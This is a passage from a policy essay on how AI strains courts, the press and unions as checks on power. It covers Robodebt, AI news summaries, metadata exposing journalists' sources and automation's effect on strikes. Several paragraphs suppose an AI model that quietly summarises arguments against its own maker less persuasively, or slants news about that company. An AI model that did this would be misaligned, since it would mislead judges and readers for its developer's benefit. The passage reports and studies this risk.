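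Australia's employment tribunal is under heavier strain. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) projects that the tribunal's workload will have grown by over 70% in three years, and calls the situation unsustainable. The statement lists AI among several causes, including tight budgets and some unusually large cases. But the Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said in a speech reported in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* that the "only reasonable inference" was that AI was the principal cause, and pointed to the AI-generated language in applications. That language is good evidence that applicants use AI, but weaker evidence that they would not have applied without it.

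Georgetown Law also objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden on the courts. This matters for contestation because a tenant or sacked worker who can finally bring a claim is using a check on power as intended. A ban on AI-written complaints would reduce the backlog partly by keeping such people out. The Fair Work Commission is instead testing early contact by staff, who try to settle suitable disputes informally within weeks. This makes sense for a dispute over one dismissal, but when a system affects thousands of people, private settlements could hide the pattern, much as Robodebt's unpublished tribunal decisions did.

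### Making automated decisions easier to challenge

Better records would help a court find out what happened when an agency used AI in a decision. American federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI (Caputo, 2026). *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" whenever they use AI in a decision, recording the system's purpose, how the agency tested and monitored it, and which version it used. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process, as it would if it rewrote the rule. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards, a principle Caputo calls "deference to audit".

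One audit could serve thousands of cases, which would help a court that is short of time. But an agency that controls its own dossier could leave out important evidence, as officials did in Robodebt when they had written legal advice and omitted its crucial point from the Cabinet proposal. An auditor whom the president can dismiss may also be reluctant to object. This risk has grown in the United States since June 2026, when the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ended the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Agencies should therefore send the records to a court or another independent body as they create them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended opening the rules and algorithms of automated systems to independent experts, and considering a body with the power to audit them.

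Interim orders stop an action while the court decides whether it is lawful. They are the most useful protection against software that could cancel 100,000 payments in an afternoon. In Germany, a formal challenge to an official decision normally suspends it automatically, though there are many exceptions. A similar rule for automated decisions would have let Robodebt's victims keep their money while they contested the debts. But if AI can write a plausible objection to anything, a polluter could easily abuse the rule to delay every clean-up order. A good compromise would be to make suspension automatic when the state takes money or benefits from an individual, and let a judge decide in other cases.

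Courts can also put the burden of proof on the operator. Robodebt instead made people pay any alleged debt they couldn't disprove. If the government had needed to prove each debt, it would have had to produce actual fortnightly earnings, and debts based on averaged income would have failed at the first hearing. The SyRI judgment shows that this approach can work even when the judges never see the model. Its main drawback is that the state will lose some cases in which it was right but had good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a fraud investigation.

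Courts could appoint technical experts to test a secret AI system in private and report to the judge. American federal judges can already appoint experts but seldom do. Many of the people qualified to examine an advanced model work for the company that built it or for one of its few competitors, so courts would need a pool of experts who publicly disclose their conflicts of interest. The pool would also need a budget that the government could not cut.

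Of these designs, placing the burden of proof on the operator probably deserves priority. An operator that knows it will lose without evidence has a strong reason to keep good records and give an expert access. Without that rule, a hostile ministry could respond to a record-keeping duty with thousands of pages of AI-written justification, and the citizen would have to find the flaw.

### AI inside the courtroom

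The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if judicial authorities use it to research and interpret facts or law, or to apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, do not count. Suppliers of high-risk systems must document them and design them to keep logs and allow human oversight. The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but must not make the final decision.

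The high-risk rules also cover systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for courts and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a scheme like Robodebt might escape the rules, because Robodebt followed a simple formula that people had written, and the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover such software.

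Judges disagree about whether to use AI themselves. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a Colombian judge who used AI to help make a ruling in 2023 and an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who consults it on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. They see no problem with independent judges choosing their own tools. Judges with long queues of cases have an obvious reason to use AI, but it can introduce errors. In October 2025, two American federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft orders that the judges later withdrew because of serious mistakes.

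Schneier and Sanders worry more about one company's product becoming dominant throughout the judiciary. An inaccurate quotation is easy to catch once somebody looks it up. A model that consistently summarised arguments against its own maker a little less persuasively would be much harder to detect, and it could influence many courts at once. They also point out that a judge may have no duty to disclose that she used AI. Courts could require disclosure whenever AI influenced the reasoning, and bar judges from using a company's model in a case that involves the company. (How courts might acquire AI tools of their own is a separate problem.)

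### When the loser does not comply

A court can order a ministry to stop, but it has no force of its own. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

On 15 March 2025, a federal judge in Washington ordered the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelans it was deporting to El Salvador under a 1798 wartime law. The planes flew on, and the government argued that they had already left American airspace. The men spent four months in a Salvadoran prison. The judge had only a few hours to act, and with an automated system he might have only seconds.

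The Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which courts had ruled against the Trump administration by mid-July 2025. In 57 of them, about a third, judges or plaintiffs accused officials of defying the court or frustrating its oversight, though some of these accusations were disputed. Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, made firmer findings in January 2026, when he listed 96 court orders in 74 cases that the immigration authorities had violated since the start of that month. Some of these violations may have come from overloaded offices rather than deliberate defiance, but either way, people who should have been free could stay in detention.

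Fines against a government work best when an outside body controls some of its funding. In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day it ignored an earlier ruling on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. Hungary still did not change its asylum rules, so even a fine that a government can't avoid may not make it comply. National courts rarely have an outside body like the Commission to collect fines for them.

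Legislators could give courts more control over enforcement by moving the marshals under judicial command. American judges can already appoint a private lawyer to prosecute contempt of court if the Justice Department declines. For automated systems, the law could also require a technical control that lets a court suspend a particular kind of decision without the ministry's cooperation. The control should only be able to pause the system, so that a hacker or a captured court could not use it to issue new commands. It would also have to run on equipment the ministry doesn't own, or the ministry could disconnect it.

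Automation also makes contempt harder to use. Contempt works by threatening people with fines or prison, and as software replaces officials, courts have fewer people to threaten. A law could require every government system to have a named official who is personally liable for carrying out court orders about it. In the United States, a president could still pardon that official for criminal contempt, as Donald Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017. Lawyers generally think a president can't pardon civil contempt, in which a judge can fine the official daily until they obey.

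## Keeping the press able to investigate and reach the public

Two journalists helped expose the Dutch benefits scandal while the country's highest administrative court was still siding with the tax authority. To do this work, reporters need income to cover months of investigation, sources who will talk to them, enough legal safety to publish, and an audience large enough to worry officials, and losing any one of these can stop them.

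Companies that run search engines and chatbots have the most influence over a newspaper's income and audience. Governments are the bigger threat to its sources, because they can demand phone, payment and camera records and use AI to search them. Either can put a newspaper in legal danger.

### How AI answers change visits to news sites

Most news sites earn money by showing visitors ads or turning some of them into subscribers. In 2024 Google began to put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary, but only 8% of visits to pages with one. On pages with a summary, they clicked on a source it cited in just 1% of visits.

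Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, which might lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) controlled for these features and for differences between users in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, and searches with summaries still led to fewer clicks. But they had to repeat the March searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so they couldn't be sure what people had originally seen, and they don't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

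An experiment gives better evidence that Google's AI summaries cause people to click less on outside websites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. When a search triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on outside websites on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it, a drop of 38%. There was no real difference between the groups on searches that triggered no summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the drop. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

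About 42% of searches triggered a summary. If the other searches led to an average of about 0.63 clicks each to outside websites, as they did for people using Google normally, summaries reduced total outside clicks by around 16%. This estimate covers all kinds of websites but only desktop computers. The effect on news may differ because Google restricts summaries for breaking stories but shows them for background questions, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), so an investigation that people look up months later may lose a larger share of clicks than today's headlines.

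Publishers report larger losses. Google search sent 33% less traffic to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. A newspaper that got 40% of its visits from Google would lose about 13% of all its visits from such a drop. In a survey cited by *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), premium publishers' Google traffic fell by a smaller median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025.

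AI summaries probably don't explain all of this. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that fewer people also went straight to news sites after May 2024, a drop that summaries on a search page can't directly cause. Google also changed its ranking system that August.

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 10% used one for news each week, up from 7% a year before, but only 1% called it their main source. Use had stopped rising in Britain and the United States, Press Gazette reports. (Google helps to fund the survey, as Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, points out.)

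Across 27 markets, 4% of survey respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% from search. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so the share among those users is about 44%. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, wrongly presented the 4% as a share of chatbot users. Even 44% is probably too high, because people seem to overstate how often they click. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people said they consistently followed the links in AI search answers, while Pew's panel did so in 1% of visits.

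The greater danger for contestation is that the company a newspaper is investigating may also control the newspaper's access to readers. In a test that began in late 2024, Google removed European news publishers from search results for 1% of its users in eight countries and reported that its advertising revenue did not change. Google's figures need outside confirmation, but if they are right, newspapers are far more dependent on Google than the reverse.

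### How accurate the answers are

People who get their news from AI answers may also get a distorted version of what reporters found. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC and reported the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

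They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common fault was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included links that did not support the claim and answers with no source. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three had them in 30% to 37%. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of problem answers fell from 51% in its first test to 37% in this one.

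The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want AI companies to give them more control over their work. In their questions, they also asked the assistants to use particular broadcasters' material where possible, which most users wouldn't do.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. Four of the six got more than 90% right, but the best systems' accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to write their own answers. All six did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When questions contained a subtle false premise, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. Over 70% of ordinary errors came from failing to find the right source. This matters for watchdog reporting because chatbots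 have much more trouble finding a small local newspaper than the BBC.

Deliberate propaganda was less of a problem than many researchers had feared. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries in search results did worse. Because fact-checkers already knew these stories were false, the tests provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would treat a new allegation against its own maker fairly.

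### How records can identify a source

In 2012 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the CIA had stopped a bomb plot in Yemen. The US Justice Department secretly obtained call records for more than 20 phone lines used by the AP and its journalists. The records listed phone numbers and call lengths, but not what was said. Investigators compared a reporter's call records with other evidence and identified Donald Sachtleben, a former FBI bomb technician, as the source. He pleaded guilty in 2013.

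Metadata, which is information about a communication rather than its content, can reveal a source because the investigator can limit the search to people who had access to the leaked material. Suppose 300 officials opened a document that later appeared in a newspaper, and the reporter met the source on three known afternoons. If each innocent official had a 2% chance of being near the reporter on any given afternoon, the chance of matching all three would be 0.02³, or eight in a million. The expected number of innocent matches among the 300 officials would be 0.0024, so location records would probably leave only one name.

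Investigators usually don't know the dates. If they looked for any three matches over 60 afternoons, about 12% of innocent officials, or around 36 people, would qualify. They could then check who had bought coffee nearby or appeared on a street camera. If 5% of the 36 matched by chance, about two innocent people would remain alongside the source. The calculation assumes that matches are independent, so it understates the danger to an official who lives next door to the newspaper. A hostile government might not care much about such mistakes, because punishing the wrong official also frightens the others.

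In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users. Investigators used to need time to match such records to a name, so governments did it mainly for serious leaks. AI that can recognise faces in video and match records from many databases could do it after every embarrassing article. Encryption hides messages but doesn't remove these records of people's movements, and switching off a phone during each meeting leaves a pattern too.

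Legal protection for metadata varies by country. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, restricts how governments can obtain any information "capable of identifying" a source, which should include metadata. In Britain, police need a judicial commissioner's approval to obtain communications data for the purpose of identifying a journalist's source. The United States has no federal law that protects reporters' sources. In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew rules that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak cases. In January 2026, FBI agents investigating a government contractor searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone and computers.

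Even strong rules tend to restrict only demands to phone companies and newsrooms, while a ministry can usually search its own door, printer and file logs without asking a judge. In 2017 The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a leaked report while checking a story. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it. The National Security Agency then found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer.

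Editors can make it harder for a government to identify a reporter's source by describing a document to officials without showing them a copy, and by keeping as few records as possible. They can also run SecureDrop, a system that lets sources send files anonymously. Legislators could require a judge's approval before a government links its staff logs with location, payment or camera data to find a source, even when it buys that data.

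### Lawsuits, licences and owners

When a car bomb killed the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017, she was facing more than 40 libel suits. Campaigners call such cases strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs. The cost of defending one may make a newspaper withdraw a story even if the claimant would lose in court. AI could search everything a newspaper has published for sentences to challenge and draft a claim over each one. It could also help the newspaper write its defence, but the newspaper would still need lawyers in court, and the claimant may be able to afford the expense of losing.

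Broadcasters are also vulnerable because they need licences. Hungary's media regulator refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, citing minor breaches such as late paperwork. The station lost its frequency in February 2021 and continued online. Other stations probably commit similar breaches. A regulator with capable AI could check every station's entire output against every licence condition, then act only against the stations it disliked.

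A regulator's threat can influence what broadcasters air, even without a formal decision. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, who chairs the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), criticised remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion purchase, said it would drop Kimmel's show. ABC suspended him the same day but brought him back within a week after a public outcry. Nexstar denied that the FCC had influenced its decision.

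When Donald Trump sued CBS in 2024 over how it edited an interview with Kamala Harris, the network's owner, Paramount, needed FCC approval for its sale to Skydance. Many lawyers considered the case weak, but Paramount settled for $16 million in July 2025, and the FCC approved the sale about three weeks later. Paramount said the lawsuit and the sale were unrelated, and no published evidence proves that it settled in exchange for approval. But an owner whose much larger business depends on the government has an obvious reason to avoid a fight over one programme.

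Growth in AI could give more media owners a reason to avoid angering the government. Larry Ellison's family now controls Paramount. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which supplies computing power to OpenAI and sells services to the government. Jeff Bezos owns The Washington Post and founded Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips. A government that awards contracts and approves power lines for data centres can pressure both men without mentioning journalism. In October 2024, Bezos stopped the Post from endorsing Kamala Harris. He denied doing so to protect his companies, but more than 250,000 subscribers reportedly cancelled.

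### What AI gives small newsrooms

AI also lets reporters read more than they otherwise could. In 2023 two small Chicago non-profits, the Invisible Institute and City Bureau, published an investigation into how police handled missing-person cases, especially those of Black women and girls. They had thousands of police misconduct files that the city had released because of a lawsuit, but the way the files were sorted made complaints about missing people hard to find.

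Trina Reynolds-Tyler of the Invisible Institute worked with volunteers to label a sample of complaints, which her team used to train a machine-learning tool called Judy. The tool found 54 relevant allegations over about four years. Reynolds-Tyler and Sarah Conway of City Bureau combined this evidence with interviews and other records and won the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for local reporting.

A small newsroom could do the same work faster with today's language models. This is a strong reason not to treat AI only as a threat to the press, since people used to be able to hide a scandal in an archive that took too much work to read. But the tool was useful only because a court case had opened the files, and reporters still had to persuade families to talk. A newsroom that uploads leaked documents to an AI company's servers may expose its source to that company, or to a government that demands the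 records. Reporters can avoid this by running an open model on their own computers.

### Remedies and who could abuse them

Most remedies give somebody power over the press, so legislators should ask what a hostile government or company could do with that power.

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| European Media Freedom Act | Sources and editorial independence | Governments, by stretching its exceptions |
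| Anti-SLAPP laws | Legal safety | Powerful defendants, by getting fair claims dismissed |
| Payment and licensing deals | Income | AI companies, by favouring some publishers or threatening to leave |
| Independently governed public funding | Income and audience | Governments, by cutting budgets or replacing boards |
| Ownership limits | Independence from owners | Regulators, by granting exceptions to allies |
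| Testing AI answers for slant | Audience | Governments or testers, by defining neutrality to suit themselves |

The European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) allows governments to seek a source's identity if an overriding public interest justifies it and, except in urgent cases, a judge or another independent authority approves first. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the body that gives approval. The act also requires fair and transparent rules for state advertising, which governments have used to reward friendly newspapers. The act is too new to have much of a record.

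Anti-SLAPP laws let judges dismiss weak cases early and make the claimant pay costs. EU countries had until May 2026 to implement a directive that does this for cross-border cases, and most American states have their own laws. Defendants have won many cases this way, but it is hard to count the stories that editors would otherwise have dropped. Powerful people can also use these laws. In 2018 a judge dismissed Stormy Daniels's defamation claim against Trump under a Texas anti-SLAPP law and ordered her to pay about $293,000, mostly for his legal fees. The EU directive may also become less effective, because it allows early dismissal only of "manifestly unfounded" claims and AI can make a bad claim look plausible.

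Publishers have earned substantial sums from payment deals but can't rely on them. Australia's 2021 bargaining law led Google and Meta to pay publishers roughly A$200 million a year, but Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing AI answers could favour large publishers, who can bargain, and leave others financially dependent on Google. A licence also wouldn't replace the subscribers and direct relationships that publishers gain when readers visit their sites. Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers opt out of AI summaries, but this wouldn't restore those visits if a summary still appeared from other sources. Payments set by a public formula and made through a fund that the AI companies don't control would make it harder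 for a company to punish one newspaper.

Public funding keeps the press from depending on AI companies but can make it depend on politicians. A 2021 comparison of 33 countries by Timothy Neff and Victor Pickard found that countries with well-funded public media tended to have healthier democracies, though this may be because healthier democracies fund public media better. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting. Funding is harder for politicians to cut in Germany, where an independent commission recommends the broadcasting fee. When the state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked an increase, the Constitutional Court imposed it in 2021.

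Some direct evidence supports limiting ownership. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that after Sinclair bought a group of American local television stations in 2017, the stations covered more national and less local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. But if a regulator can waive the limit, it can demand something from the company in return, as Nexstar's position in 2025 shows. Legislators should therefore write the limit into law with few exceptions. They could also bar companies that control leading AI systems from owning major news outlets, though this would deprive some newspapers of a rich owner willing to cover losses.

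Outside testing could reveal whether an AI's answers favour a political party or the company that developed it. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of about 3,000 prompts that covers sourcing, factual accuracy and political neutrality. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards, other specialists grade sample answers, and AI judges learn to apply the same standards at scale. The specialists' agreement on the type of source an answer cited was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on whether a source was state-controlled, a label the test gives to Al Jazeera but not the BBC, was lower, at 0.69. The AI judges for sourcing and facts run on OpenAI's models, which also generated some of the answers used to check those judges.

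Governments could turn such tests into a way of demanding favourable answers. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Testing is safer if several independent groups do it with different methods and publish their prompts after each round, and if no official can penalise a company for its political score. Election law could impose duties of disclosure and outside access on chatbots, and these should also cover how a company's systems treat news about the company.

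## Keeping unions able to bargain and strike

Unions can pressure a government or company by striking, in addition to the pressure it faces when newspapers reveal what it is doing. When enough people stop work, a firm loses sales and a ministry can't deliver its services, even if no court or editor supports the strikers. Unions have this power only as long as employers need their members. This need is the economic form of the cooperation constraint, and automation could weaken it directly.

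### Why elites gave workers the vote

During the nineteenth century, the ruling classes of Western Europe gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did this to avoid revolution. The rich could have offered money instead, but the vote was much harder to take back, and the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed.

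To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the average income is 100, and the poor, who make up 80% of the population, each earn 50. In a democracy they would vote for a 40% tax and share the proceeds equally among everyone, which would raise their income to 70. A revolution would destroy half the economy but let the poor divide the rest, leaving each with 62.5. They would therefore accept democracy, but they would revolt if nothing were redistributed.

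The rich could try paying the same transfer only in years when the poor were organised enough to revolt. The poor would then get 70 in those years and 50 in the others. If they value next year's income at 90% of this year's, this satisfies them only if they can threaten revolt in at least 58% of years. If they can do so less often, the rich have to extend the vote.

A very strong labour movement might get welfare payments instead of political rights, because its constant threat makes the promise of future payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. The prediction is less secure than the basic argument, because they later corrected the formal proposition behind it, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction.

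AI might change the outcome in this example, although the model isn't about AI. If automated police made a revolution so destructive that the poor would end up with less than 50, the rich would not need to offer anything. The model also assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote once the poor have it, but backsliding governments can make a vote worth much less without withdrawing it.

Scholars disagree about how often fear of revolt explains democracy. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Other explanations are that elites' values changed, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, especially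 to women's suffrage, but think the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

The theory fits recent cases less well. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) examined the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets. Only 55% to 58% fitted the theory, even on what they call an extremely generous definition. In other cases, foreign powers were decisive, or rulers gave up power without mass pressure because they expected to protect their interests under the new rules.

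### What workers' movements have achieved

*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) provides more direct evidence about workers. It records which social groups dominated mass movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to lead to democracy. The evidence for middle-class movements was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that industrial workers did well because they could coordinate through unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties.

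Workers may also be more likely to protest where democracy is already likely, which would make their movements look more effective than they were. *Who Revolt?*, a working-paper version of the study, tried to account for this and still found a particularly robust relationship between workers' movements and democracy. But such tests can't rule out this explanation, and the results mostly come from a century when factories and mines were central to rich economies.

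Unions have a much poorer record against elected governments that dismantle democracy step by step. *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"* (Ahlquist and Ntounias, 2026) reviews 11 cases of backsliding this century and finds none in which unions played a key role in the resistance. In Poland, unions became a core part of the coalition that supported the government. In rich democracies, antidemocratic parties did not win fewer votes where unions were stronger.

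Ahlquist and Ntounias blame the decline of two kinds of power. Structural power comes from workers' ability to disrupt production, and associational power comes from their membership, money and organisation. Fewer than 6% of American private-sector workers now belong to a union, down from about 35% in the mid-20th century. Many unions rely instead on legal rights they won when they were stronger, which a hostile government can remove. In March 2025, Donald Trump ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies by executive order, citing national security.

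Unions can still be useful in a crisis. Within hours of President Yoon declaring martial law in December 2024, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions was organising a general strike. The strike came too late to explain the National Assembly's vote that night to lift martial law, but it added to the pressure on Yoon afterwards.

On 27 March 2023 Israel's main union federation, the Histadrut, called a general strike against a plan to weaken the courts. Flights stopped leaving the main airport, and the prime minister suspended the plan that evening. But in July parliament passed part of it, and the federation didn't strike. *Workers for Democracy* (2026), which compares Israel with Poland, argues that coalitions can help unions mobilise but can also keep them out of political struggles.

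### What automation does to a strike

Suppose a firm earns 10 million a day, and its union, which can fund a strike for 30 days, makes a pay demand that would cost the firm 100 million. If automation keeps 10% of output running during a strike, the firm loses 9 million a day. The union can then threaten it with a loss of 270 million, so the firm would do better to accept the demand. If automation keeps 80% running, the firm loses 2 million a day and the threat shrinks to 60 million, so it would do better to refuse and wait for the strike to end.

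| Output that continues | Loss per day | Loss in 30 days | Days needed to cost the firm 270 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 million | 270 million | 30 |
| 50% | 5 million | 150 million | 54 |
| 80% | 2 million | 60 million | 135 |
| 95% | 0.5 million | 15 million | 540 |

The example treats lost sales as the firm's entire loss. A real firm would save on wages and materials during a strike, but it might also lose some customers for good. Automated production may also decline if the strikers include the people who maintain the machines. If output falls from 80% by ten points each week, the 30-day loss rises to 110 million.

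Automation could make the strike fund last longer, because fewer members would need strike pay. If the workforce shrank from 5,000 to 1,000, a fund built up for 5,000 could support the remaining members for 150 days, allowing the union to threaten a loss of 300 million. But the union could probably do this only once, since it would have a fifth of the members to refill the fund.

Employers have benefited from this effect with much simpler machines. In August 1983, almost 700,000 American telephone workers struck against AT&T and its subsidiaries for about three weeks. Automatic switching kept most calls going, and managers stood in for operators, though requests for repairs and installations piled up.

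Legal limits on strikes also weaken the threat a union can make. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, reports that a 2024 reform in Finland caps political strikes, those against government policy, at 24 hours. In the example, a one-day strike would cost the highly automated firm just 2 million. CEPS adds that Italy's transport minister has repeatedly used administrative orders to curb strikes. The Economic Policy Institute points out that the main federal labour law in the United States excludes millions of workers who have little or no right to strike. Cornell and Dukes (2025), in *Strikes and the Struggle for Democracy*, argue that such restrictions also leave citizens less able to defend democratic institutions.

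### How much work AI has taken over

Labour economists use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with or do, which is different from the exposure of a check. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80% of American workers had jobs in which language models could affect at least 10% of their tasks. They counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. An exposed worker hasn't necessarily been replaced, since she may simply be finishing a report in half the time.

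As of late 2026, there is no good evidence that AI has displaced workers across the economy, though young people may be an exception. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to employment in less exposed ones. Firms can produce such a gap without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. Economists still disagree about how much of the gap AI caused.

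These figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a strike. If AI can do half of everybody's work but only the union's members can do the other half, production still stops when they walk out. A union needs to know how much output would continue without its members, and for how long. It could estimate this roughly from past stoppages and the employer's plans for keeping the business running in an emergency.

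### When governments need fewer taxpayers

Automation could also weaken workers' influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that may in future be funded by AI profits with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Such a government has less reason to listen to its citizens or educate them, and it can use the money to keep the army and social elites loyal.

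*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, overstates the evidence for this argument when it says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries, and their rulers have shared enough oil money for citizens to live comfortably without giving them the power to remove the government.

Political scientists also dispute whether oil causes dictatorship. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, often from before they produced oil, and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over from foreign oil companies and began to keep much more of the revenue. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil,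 and it has remained one.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effects of a resource depend heavily on who owns it, and governments can set the rules on ownership and tax. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but software and equipment at about 5%. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, proposes taxing the two equally at the margin and giving workers property rights over their data. Equal taxes would discourage automation that is profitable only because of the tax advantage, but would make little difference if AI became far cheaper than people.

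A tax on AI use would raise money for citizens, but it would also make the government depend on AI companies for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that distributes AI wealth would gain economic leverage over the people who receive it.

Alaska has had a mild form of this problem. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the money still needed the legislature's approval. In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full dividends, but the legislature paid less. Voters could at least punish a governor who cut their income. Where elections are weak, citizens would be safer owning shares in their own names than relying on an annual payment, though a government could still confiscate the shares.

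### Software that watches organisers

Workers have to organise before they can strike, and employers have used software to detect organising. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain, scored its stores on how likely their staff were to unionise. The scores drew on more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and the distance to the nearest union. Later that year, Amazon advertised for analysts to track threats that included labour organising, then withdrew the advertisements and said they had been a mistake.

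Some cases are harder to interpret. In 2019 Google added a tool to its employees' browsers that reported calendar events involving more than 100 people or more than ten rooms. Employees suspected that managers wanted to find organisers, but Google said it wanted to reduce calendar spam.

None of this required advanced AI. A language model could read every message on a firm's systems and work out whom colleagues turn to for advice about pay, even if nobody mentioned a union. The firm could then give those people worse shifts or move them to different sites, and each decision would look ordinary on its own.

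American law bars employers from spying on union activity, but its enforcement depends partly on the president. In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and for most of that year the board had too few members to decide cases.

### Contracts and works councils

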